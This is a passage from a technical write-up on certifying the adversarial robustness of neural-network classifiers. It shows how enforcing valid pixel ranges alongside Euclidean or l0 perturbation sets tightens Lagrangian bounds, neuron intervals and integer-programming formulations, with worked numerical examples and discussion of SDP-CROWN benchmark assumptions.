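$$\min_x \; g^\top x + h \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \hat{x}\| \le \rho, \quad l \le x \le u.$$

We give the ball constraint the multiplier $1/(2t)$ with $t > 0$ and keep the limits as they are. The Lagrangian is

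$$g^\top x + h + \frac{1}{2t}\left(\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 - \rho^2\right),$$

and its minimiser within the limits has the same form as in the projection onto a hyperplane:

$$x_i(t) = \text{clip}(\hat{x}_i - t g_i).$$

Here the search stops when the distance from $\hat{x}$ reaches $\rho$, not when the margin reaches zero. The distance never decreases as $t$ grows. If it stays below $\rho$ for every $t$, the ball has no effect and the minimum is at a corner of the box. The squared distance is quadratic in $t$ between consecutive values at which an input reaches its limit, so an algorithm can sort those values and find the exact answer, as it can for the projection.

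For example, let $\hat{x} = (0.9, 0.2)$ with inputs between 0 and 1, let the margin be $1.7 - x_1 - x_2$, and let $\rho = 0.45$. Over the ball alone, the smallest margin is $0.6 - 0.45\sqrt2 \approx -0.04$, which does not prove that the decision is stable. With the input limits, $x_1$ can rise by only 0.1, and $x_2$ can then rise by about 0.439. The smallest margin is therefore about 0.061, so the decision is stable for all valid inputs within the ball.

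By weak duality, every $t > 0$ gives a valid bound. Here $t = 0.5$ is not the best choice, but it gives a Lagrangian bound of 0.0575, which still proves robustness. A verifier could therefore adjust $t$ by gradient steps together with the slopes of the ReLU lines. Each step takes about as much computation as the closed form, because clipping handles the limits without a multiplier for each pixel.

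A linear bound can also certify a smaller radius when the proof fails at the chosen one. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019) takes linear lower bounds on the margins that hold within a radius $\rho$ and measures the distance $d_c$ from $\hat{x}$ to the nearest hyperplane where one of them reaches zero. The smaller of $\rho$ and $d_c$ is a certified radius. For valid images, the method measures the distance only to hyperplane points inside the box. In the two-input example with $\rho = 0.5$, this raises the certified radius from 0.424 to 0.5.

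*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) solves the closely related problem of finding the smallest valid change that alters the decision of a linear approximation to the classifier. It uses the solutions as attacks to check how tight its lower bounds are.

### Tighter limits for the neurons

The same minimisation gives the pre-activation bounds, since each neuron's input is a linear function of the image in the first layer and has linear bounds in later layers. Limiting pixels to their valid range can then make a neuron's relaxation unnecessary. Suppose two pixels are black, $\hat{x} = (0, 0)$, and a neuron receives $0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.7$. In a ball of radius 1, this input lies between $-1.7$ and $0.3$, so the verifier has to replace the ReLU with lines. But reaching $0.3$ requires a negative $x_2$, which is not a valid pixel value. With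 the range enforced, the input lies between $-1.5$ and $-0.1$, so the neuron is always off and needs no relaxation.

The benefit grows from layer to layer because narrower intervals give tighter bounding lines, which in turn give narrower intervals in the next layer. In the first layer, the intervals from the ball and the box are exact for each neuron separately.

This improvement takes more computation. Each neuron has its own coefficients $g$, so a verifier needs one search for the neuron's lower limit and another for its upper limit. With the ball alone, it only needs to compute a norm. Voráček and Hein also lose closed forms when they include the range for their nearest-prototype classifiers. They first compute the bounds without the range, which remain valid and often have closed forms, and only then turn to the harder problems that include it.

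The input range does not help methods that describe a hidden layer only by a ball whose radius is a product of spectral norms, because those norms also count directions that the range rules out. A tighter box could still improve the extension of SDP-CROWN that intersects the ball or ellipsoid with a box, though this extension needs one more multiplier per neuron.

### Evidence from other verifiers

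*On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) studies networks whose weights are $-1$, 0 or 1 and whose neurons return only two values. Kim and Luedtke require every input value to be a multiple of $1/q$ between 0 and 1, so their proofs cover exactly the images that can occur. Limiting the Euclidean size of the perturbation gives an integer program with a convex quadratic constraint, but they mainly measure the perturbation by the sum of absolute changes.

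Their formulation depends on the range. Let $s$ be a neuron's weighted sum and $y \in \{0, 1\}$ its output. Suppose the range guarantees $s \ge -784$, and the neuron switches on at $s \ge 100$. The program can then use the linear constraint $s \ge -784 + 884y$, which requires $s \ge 100$ when $y = 1$ and nothing new when $y = 0$. This constraint would not exist without a lower limit on $s$.

However, the relaxation is loose if it uses the range alone. With fractional $y$, the constraint allows $y = 0.89$ at $s = 0$, where the real neuron is off. If the perturbation radius guarantees $s \ge -50$, the constraint becomes $s \ge -50 + 150y$, which allows $y$ to be at most 0.33 at $s = 0$. Kim and Luedtke report that constraints of this type leave a large gap between the integer program and its relaxation. They reduce the gap layer by layer, starting from the valid inputs within the radius and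 solving small integer programs to find neurons whose output cannot change. They could then verify larger perturbations within a time limit than earlier integer-programming methods could.

A similar result holds for attacks that change only a few pixels, but by any amount within the valid range. The images that differ from $\hat{x}$ in at most $k$ pixels do not form a convex set. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) proves that the smallest convex set containing them is the intersection of the box with a polytope. The polytope limits the sum of all pixel changes, each measured as a fraction of the largest change the range allows in that direction.

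Dropping the box here enlarges the set very little but weakens the bounds considerably. With 20 pixels and $k = 2$, the polytope's volume exceeds that of the intersection by only 0.002%. Now suppose $k = 3$ and the pixels with the most influence can lower the margin by 5, 1 and 1. The margin can fall by 7 over the intersection but by 15 over the polytope alone, because one pixel may then move three times as far as the range allows. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their exact bounds to a leading verifier for such attacks, the verifier ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. This speedup is relative to the verifier's previous bounds, so it does not isolate the contribution of the box.

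For a Euclidean ball, volume instead overstates how much the box affects a linear bound. Around a black-and-white MNIST image, the box leaves only one part in $2^{784}$ of a ball of radius 1. But if it blocks changes in the coordinates that carry half of the squared weight, the bound changes by a factor of only $\sqrt2$.

### What the Euclidean benchmarks assume

The Euclidean benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 do not include the pixel range. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu and colleagues let the image vary over the whole ball and used the same ball as the input constraint for the linear and semidefinite programs in their comparison. Their affine-image version also uses a ball or an ellipsoid, and starts the bound propagation from the closed-form minimum over that set. The certificates hold for valid images but may be smaller than necessary. Replacing the closed-form minimum with the clipped search would keep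 the rest of the procedure valid.

Chiu and colleagues do not state whether the attack that sets their ceilings keeps pixels between 0 and 1. If it does not, the ceilings may be too low for valid images, because some of the adversarial examples used to compute them may have pixels outside that range.

A difference in whether pixels had to be valid could explain the conflict on the fully connected MNIST network, where Chiu and Zhang's method reached 53%, below the 2025 ceiling of 54% but above the 2026 ceiling of 50.5%. Chiu and Zhang's original program requires valid pixels. If the 2025 run kept that requirement and the 2026 attack allowed invalid pixels, the 53% and the 50.5% could both be correct. But the description of the 2025 run mentions only the limit on perturbation size, so this explanation is uncertain.
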